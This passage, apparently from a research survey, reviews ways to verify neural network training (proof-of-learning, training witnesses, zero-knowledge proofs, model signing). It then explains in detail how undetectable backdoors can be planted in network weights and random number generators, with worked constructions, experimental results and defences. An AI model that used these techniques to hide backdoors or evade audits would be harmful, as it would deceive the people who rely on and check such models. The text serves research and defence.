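Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Using 1% of the examples, it detected checkpoints they had faked by interpolating linearly between two real ones, and a transcript they had pieced together from two different runs. They estimate that their new tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any intervals that the verifier repeats.

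Hidden extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't measure the loss on examples they don't have. Adding 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary text made the weights move noticeably further in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed the difference. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss modest additions in a few segments, and they say it can't yet find inserted backdoors or small direct changes to the weights. A backdoor attacker is most likely to make those changes, so the method is better at detecting large lies about the data than at showing that a model has no backdoors.

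The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data doesn't exist before training. And the trainer has to show the verifier the data, the code and the weights, which many companies would refuse to do. Shavit suggests that the two sides could run the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both trust.

### Recording every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the trainer's computers. The software records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update and links the fingerprints in a chain, so nobody can remove or replace one without breaking the chain. It calculates each fingerprint from combinations of many weights, so a secret change has to alter either the fingerprint or many weights, which makes the change easier to detect. The software also repeats a random sample of updates during training, and the verifier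 only has to read the resulting certificate.

In tests with a language model of 2.02 billion weights, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Liu and Sharma report that repeating 1% of the updates was almost certain to detect substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning.

The 1% sample can miss an attack that needs only a few updates. If the false data affects 50 updates, the chance that the sample misses all of them is 0.99^50, or about 60%. That chance falls to 1% at about 460 updates. These figures assume that repeating the sampled updates is the only way to notice the false data.

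The practical version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't copy, change or imitate it, which they describe as an engineering assumption rather than a proven guarantee. A determined trainer has complete control of the machine.

Their method also assumes that the verifier has the correct initial weights. If the client regenerated them from a shared seed, the certificate links those weights to the finished model. But if the client accepted reordered weights from the trainer, honest training would produce a valid certificate for a crippled network.

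### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show a client that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the private data or requiring the client to repeat the work. Unlike Proof-of-Learning, it doesn't depend on the client choosing the right intervals. The client can check the proof quickly, but the trainer needs a great deal of computation to produce it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a model, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before.

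Liu and Sharma cite zkDL, a system published in 2025 that takes just under a second to prove each update of a network with 10 million weights. At one second each, the 78,000 updates in Jia and colleagues' experiments would take about 22 hours to prove. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 12 minutes per update, or more than two years for 100,000 updates. This extrapolation is rough because the time also depends on the network's design, the batch size and the hardware.

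Proving that fine-tuning was done correctly may become practical sooner. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls methods that train a small set of added weights the natural starting point, because the large base model stays fixed. The trainer can also combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run.

Another way to save computation is to prove only a model's test score. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a model with certain fixed but secret weights reaches a claimed score on a set of test texts. The computation needed for such a proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. But a backdoored model also scores well on ordinary texts, so it could have a valid proof too.

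Even a proof of every update covers only what its statement includes. If the statement takes the initial weights as given, a trainer can start from a reordered table and still prove that every update was correct. To prevent this, the statement must also include how the generator produced the weights from the agreed seed. If the trainer poisoned the data, the proof confirms only that the trainer used that data, so someone still has to inspect the data.

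### Signed checkpoints

Most people who download a checkpoint don't receive a training transcript with it. They can check its hash, but an attacker can defeat that check by replacing both the file and the published hash. A digital signature is harder to forge because the publisher creates it with a private key. Anyone can verify it with the matching public key.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has developed a common format for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the format two months later. A single signature covers a list of the hashes of every file in a model, including the weights, the settings and the tokeniser. The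 signature is a separate file, so publishers don't have to change the model.

According to *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA has used the format since March 2025 to sign all of its own models in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF reports working with Kaggle, Google's data science platform, on a prototype that signs models automatically when their authors upload them. This spares authors extra work, but someone who breaks into an author's account could probably upload a signed model too.

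Signatures protect well against attackers who tamper with another publisher's weights, for example by editing a link or replacing a file on a server. Google (2023) gives the example of PoisonGPT, a language model that researchers altered to spread false information and then uploaded under a name resembling the original publisher's. Such a model would either fail the signature check or be traceable to whoever signed it. This works only if users check who signed the model as well as whether the signature is valid.

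A signature, like a checksum, is not evidence that the weights were harmless when the publisher signed them. An honest publisher can fine-tune a backdoored model and sign the result without knowing about the backdoor. Google acknowledges that users can't learn everything they want to know about a model from its signature, and recommends combining signing with records of how the publisher built the model.

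Maruseac and colleagues plan to add details such as the hardware and the sources of the training data to the signed file. A publisher could also include the seed and the hash of a training transcript. The signature would prevent the publisher from changing these details unnoticed, but somebody would still have to obtain the transcript and check it.

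## Since 2022: backdoors that look like honest random weights

Row averages and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test each detect one kind of irregularity in initial weights. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a trainer of one simple kind of network can draw initial weights that contain a backdoor but pass every efficient test. The trainer tampers only with the random draw, so repeating the training from those weights would not reveal the tampering.

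### What undetectable means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of programs. The first trains a network to give one of two answers, and also produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the network gives the opposite answer.

Suppose a test reads the complete description of a network, including every weight, and answers yes or no. The backdoor is white-box undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

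|P(yes for a backdoored network) − P(yes for an honest network)|

is negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the size n of the problem grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The guarantee holds even if the trainer also shows the client the random numbers that went into the network.

A weaker kind of backdoor works for any classifier. The trainer adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if it is, overrides the classifier's answer. Someone who can only query the network will not find an input that triggers the override, because that would require forging a signature, but someone who reads the weights may discover the component.

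### Random Fourier features

The white-box construction uses random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007 as a cheap substitute for methods that classify an input by its similarity to known examples. The network computes a list of features and then takes a weighted sum:

Φ(x) = cos(2π(Gx + b)), answer = sign of w · Φ(x).

G is a table of Gaussian random numbers with one row for each feature, and b is a list of random numbers between 0 and 1. The cosine applies to each entry separately. Training adjusts only w, the weights of the linear classifier on top, and leaves G and b unchanged.

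A malicious trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each row g of G from a distribution that looks Gaussian, but in which g · s is always very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds s to an input. Each feature then becomes

cos(2π(g · (x + s) + b)) = cos(2π(g · x + b) + 2π(g · s)).

If g · s = k + ½ for some whole number k, the extra angle is 2πk + π. The k full turns don't change the cosine, but the remaining half turn reverses its sign. This happens to every feature, so the weighted sum also changes sign and the network gives the opposite answer.

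The table shows this for a network with two inputs and two features, where x = (1, 0.5) and s = (1, 1).

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Row g | 0.7, −1.2 | 1.9, −0.4 |
| g · s | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| b | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| g · x + b | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Feature for x | 0.588 | 0.809 |
| g · (x + s) + b | −0.35 | 3.4 |
| Feature for x + s | −0.588 | −0.809 |

If training has set w to (0.6, −0.3), the weighted sum is 0.110 for x and −0.110 for x + s. Adding s would also reverse the sign for any other w, so the trainer can train w honestly.

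In the real construction, g · s differs slightly from the half, so the features are only approximately reversed. The proof therefore assumes that no input lies extremely close to the boundary between the two answers. Most entries of the secret vector are zero. If each input has 10,000 entries, for example, the trainer could choose a secret vector that changes only 100 of them, by about 2 each.

The backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the change can subtract one from the other to get s and then use it on any other input.

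### Why no efficient test finds the secret vector

The proof relies on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which Bruna and others defined in 2021. A solver receives many Gaussian random vectors, each paired with a number between 0 and 1. The solver has to tell whether these numbers are random or whether each one is the fractional part of its vector's inner product with a secret vector, plus a small error.

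Bruna and others showed that an efficient solution would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that finding such vectors is hard, and they rely on that difficulty for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The rows of the tampered G correspond to the vectors whose paired number is close to one half.

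Goldwasser and colleagues then show that a test for the backdoor would solve the same problem of telling an honest table from a tampered one. Given either table, a solver could train w on top of it in the normal way and apply the test to the finished network. Under the lattice assumption, no such efficient test exists.

Ordinary statistical tests fail because the rows differ from Gaussian vectors only in fine detail along one unknown direction, that of the secret vector s. Along s, the rows form thin parallel layers, hence the distribution's name, "Gaussian pancakes". If s has ten non-zero entries of the kind described above, the layers are about 0.16 apart, but the formula for the distribution implies that the variance along s differs from that of an honest draw by less than one part in 10^300. Singular values, which would expose a checkerboard of reordered weights, therefore look normal.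 A tester who knew s would see the layers immediately, so the security depends entirely on how hard it is to find s.

The theorem describes what happens as networks grow. It doesn't say how large a network must be before a search for s becomes impractical.

### The ReLU version and networks that train every layer

Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar backdoor for a network with one layer of ReLU neurons. Its first-layer weights are random, and it outputs yes if the neurons' average output exceeds a threshold. The malicious trainer draws the weights with slightly more variance along one secret direction. When the attacker adds a multiple of that direction to an input, the neurons' weighted sums spread further from zero, both positive and negative. ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average output rises above the threshold.

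Finding the direction is a case of sparse principal component analysis, which searches for a direction of extra variance that involves only a few coordinates. This is assumed to be hard because of another conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can tell a random graph from one with a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to each other.

The guarantee is weaker than the one for Fourier features. The backdoor can turn a no into a yes but not the reverse, and the paper only sketches the proof that it works. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a test's advantage over guessing goes to zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense.

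The network is also too simple to be useful. With many honest random neurons, the average output is about 0.4 times the length of the input vector, so anyone can raise it by adding a long vector in almost any direction to the input. If the secret direction has twice the normal variance and the input has length 1, adding an unrelated vector of length 1.5 raises the average by about 80%, while adding a vector of the same length in the secret direction raises it by about 135%.

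Neither construction applies to ordinary deep networks, where training changes every layer. The Fourier backdoor needs each g · s to stay near a half, and moving it by a quarter is enough to stop the reversal. The letter that Jesus and colleagues hid in a weight table remained visible after long training, but a picture can stay recognisable through many small changes that would ruin this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive gradient descent on the layer that contains it.

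### An implementation in ordinary Python

In several 2026 papers, researchers tried to bring these results closer to practice. All the papers discussed here are preprints, which do not require peer review.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues reported in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that they had built the Fourier construction with two standard Python numerical libraries. Their main network had 64 inputs and 1,200 features, and the secret vector had ten non-zero entries. The backdoored network was right 68.8% of the time on clean data, compared with 68.4% for an honest one.

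At first, the secret vector reversed only 86.9% of the answers, because the program let the inner products stray too far from one half and the small errors added up over 1,200 features. A stricter setting raised the rate to 99.8–99.9%, and in nine other combinations of sizes the rate was at least 99.9%.

Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests and found no significant difference between the backdoored and honest networks. Three tests checked whether the entries of G followed a bell curve and whether G had unusual singular values. The other three compared the networks' outputs. The tests also found no significant difference between two honest networks.

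These results show that the backdoor works, but they are poor evidence that it is undetectable. None of the six tests searches for a secret direction, so a table of this kind would probably pass them even if a better test could find s easily. The largest table had only 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues caution that they chose their sizes for convenience and did not check them against any known threshold for hardness. They compare the problem to factoring, which is hard in general but easy for small numbers.

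The experiment also raises doubts about how much the secret vector is worth. A random vector used in its place reversed 49% of the answers, so someone without the key would need only about two attempts on average to change an answer. This is because the features react strongly to any change in the input. For an honest table with many features, the similarity between the feature lists of two inputs a distance r apart is

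exp(−2π²r²),

which is already down to 0.17 at a distance of 0.3. The secret vector in the main experiment has a length of 6.3. If the inputs are close enough together for the classifier to find useful similarities between them, the secret vector moves an input far outside their normal range.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes the related criticism that an efficient attacker can outperform the Fourier backdoor without knowing the key. The key holder's one remaining advantage is knowing in advance that the same change will work on nearly every input.

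Collins and colleagues mention that using the backdoor could also expose it. If the network's operator records its inputs, the same change might show up in many otherwise unrelated ones. The proof covers only what a tester can learn from the network, not from such records.

### Backdoors in pre-trained image models

Two papers from May 2026 apply the idea of a hidden direction of extra variance to modern image classifiers. Both methods alter the weights after training, so they threaten people who download a checkpoint more than people who initialise a network themselves.

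In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) changed the fully connected layers at the end of pre-trained networks. They added a small signal along secret directions to some of the weights, then added Gaussian noise to hide it. The experiments covered nine combinations of network and dataset. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 99.5% of images for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. Three detectors that search for triggers, including Neural Cleanse, had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

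Trained weights don't come from a known distribution, so there is no honest random draw to compare with. Choudhary and colleagues instead compare the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has similar noise added but no signal. Their proof relies on counting this copy as an honest model. Under the sparse principal component assumption, no efficient test can reliably tell the two networks apart.

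Eggen and colleagues object that normal training wouldn't produce the noisy copy. The proof doesn't rule out that a client who looked for added noise might reject both versions. A client who had the original weights could compare them with the weights they received.

Another difficulty is that the backdoored networks were between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals. If the signal caused this loss, a client with enough test images could use accuracy to tell a backdoored network from the noisy copy. If the noise caused it, the copy doesn't classify every image as the original does, which it is supposed to do under certain conditions. The proof describes a limit for large networks, so the loss doesn't refute it, but it suggests that the networks in the experiments were not close to that limit.

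Eggen and colleagues add an extra linear layer near the end of a network before training. After training, they stretch the layer's weights along a direction that separates two classes, then merge it into the output layer so that the network has its usual shape. To attack the network, they calculate a change to an image of one class that pushes it along this direction until the network classifies it as the other. The attack had high success rates on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and the networks lost almost no accuracy. None of the five defences they tried removed the backdoor without making the network unusable.

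They argue that every network that separates classes already contains such directions, so an attacker only has to find and strengthen one. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detecting this attack is intractable when the client has no clean model for comparison. Unlike the random direction hidden by the 2022 construction for ReLU neurons, this direction comes from the data, so an auditor with examples of both classes could try to estimate it. That makes the older hardness results less relevant.

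### Hidden even from unlimited computing power

The guarantees above apply only to efficient tests. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues claimed a stronger guarantee for a network whose random first layer is nearly indistinguishable from an honest one, even with unlimited computing power.

The first layer is a table A of Gaussian random numbers that turns n inputs into a much smaller number m of outputs. As with Fourier features, training doesn't change it. The trainer chooses a secret vector z whose entries are all 1 or −1, and draws the rows of A so that each row's inner product with z is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore hardly changes the numbers that the first layer passes to the later layers.

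This backdoor makes the network respond almost identically to two very different inputs, rather than reversing its answers. An attacker could use it to get a forbidden item past a filter. In a demonstration on Fashion-MNIST, a network rated a picture of an ankle boot as more similar to an altered version of itself than to a picture of another ankle boot.

An honest table also contains such vectors. There are 2^n lists of n ones and minus ones, and if m is much smaller than n, some of them will nearly cancel in every row by chance. Under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can find one efficiently. The trainer avoids the search by choosing the vector first and then a table to match it. The only statistical trace is that tables with unusually many such vectors come up slightly more often than they would by chance.

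Bogdanov and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no test can have an advantage greater than

√(m/n).

With 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs this is 0.1, and with a million inputs it is 0.01. They also describe an efficient test that achieves roughly this advantage, so the trace is small but not negligible. If a supplier delivered a hundred or more such networks, each with a new secret vector, the advantages could add up to a clear signal.

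In theory, the secret vector is stronger than any an outsider can find, by a factor that grows roughly as 2^(n/m). In the first example, that factor is about 10^30. With weights stored at ordinary 32-bit precision, the advantage would be far smaller unless the attacker found a way to correct for rounding, because with 10,000 inputs, rounding errors would typically shift each inner product by a few millionths.

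Besides having a fixed Gaussian first layer, the network must take whole-number inputs within a limited range, as pixel values often are. Its later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. This excludes plain ReLU, which can erase a difference, but allows a variant that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. The result therefore covers deeper networks than the 2022 constructions do, but not the usual ones in which training changes every layer.

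### Randomness that the trainer does not control

A client who can't find a backdoor in the random weights can still prevent the trainer from choosing those weights. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them honestly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The shared seed described in the previous section is a version of joint generation.

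This also works against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. An honest table contains suitable secret vectors, but the trainer would have to search for one after seeing the table, with no advantage over anyone else.

The client also needs proof that the trainer used the agreed numbers and trained correctly, which takes a lot of computation (see the previous section). Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this but see a more serious limit when the client hires the trainer for expertise as well as computing power. A client who doesn't prescribe the algorithm has nothing exact to check the training against, and they leave this case to future research.

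### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A client can also try to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists, for example by training the delivered network a little further. With random Fourier features, this can't help if the client retrains only w, because the reversal works for any w.

Changing G is more promising, since G contains nothing that the network has learned. For the secret vector of length 6.3, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to every entry of G would shift each g · s by about half a unit. By the cosine formula, this would remove more than 99% of the average reversal, though that figure comes from a calculation, not an experiment. The client would then have to retrain w for the altered features, and a client who can do that could just as well draw a new G.

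Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, can be rebuilt so that further training by gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. A small change to any one weight can affect at most one vote, so the output stays the same and the gradient is zero. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would probably notice that nothing changed. Threshold units are also rare in practice because gradient descent can't train them.

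The 2022 paper's other proposal is input smoothing. The client adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the network's outputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged outputs for two inputs a distance r apart differ by at most

(e√2 / σ) · r ≈ 3.8 · r / σ.

This holds for any network, even one built maliciously, so enough noise prevents a small change to the input from having a large effect.

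But the client has to know roughly how large the attacker's change is. This bound requires σ to be about 49 to guarantee that a vector of length 6.3 shifts the output by less than 0.5. A tighter standard bound still requires about 10. If the inputs are typically around 1, that much noise would obscure them. Goldwasser and colleagues recognise that more noise makes the network less accurate, and that an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a larger change.

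Smoothing also needs genuinely random numbers, and Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed in 2023 that an attacker can tamper with these too. Choudhary and colleagues still recommend more research on such defences because they consider detection fundamentally limited.

### Compromised random number generators

The trainer doesn't need the client's data to draw the tampered G, because the distribution of G depends only on the secret vector and the number of inputs. In principle, the supplier of a software library could therefore plant the Fourier backdoor too, with no more information than the reordering attack requires. A monitor that checks the distribution of the generated numbers, as RNGGuard does, would find nothing unusual.

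Cryptographers have dealt with a similar threat. In 2007, Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could contain a backdoor that let whoever chose its constants predict its output. Goldwasser and colleagues write that this case and Edward Snowden's revelations increased concern about backdoors in standardised cryptography.

A recent attack on image generators also manipulates random numbers, but not the initial weights. Diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into an image step by step. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the function that supplies this noise with one that returns numbers chosen by the attacker. The model's weights stay identical to the official release, so neither a checksum nor a test of the weights detects the attack.

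When the user typed a prompt that the attacker had anticipated, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's chosen image exactly in 100 trials. When the attacker did not know the prompt, the images resembled the chosen one much less, scoring 0.22 to 0.28 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for ordinary random noise. The images passed an automatic safety filter 98% to 100% of the time.

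You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable, but this applies only to inspections of the model and its images. Someone who inspected the software could find the altered function by comparing the installed library with a clean copy. The simplest version of the attack always returns the same noise, so running one prompt twice would produce the same image twice.

The defence takes random numbers from a device that measures quantum processes and passes them directly to the model. It reduced average similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 1.00 to 0.18. It works because the numbers bypass the compromised function, so an ordinary generator outside the attacker's reach should also stop this attack.
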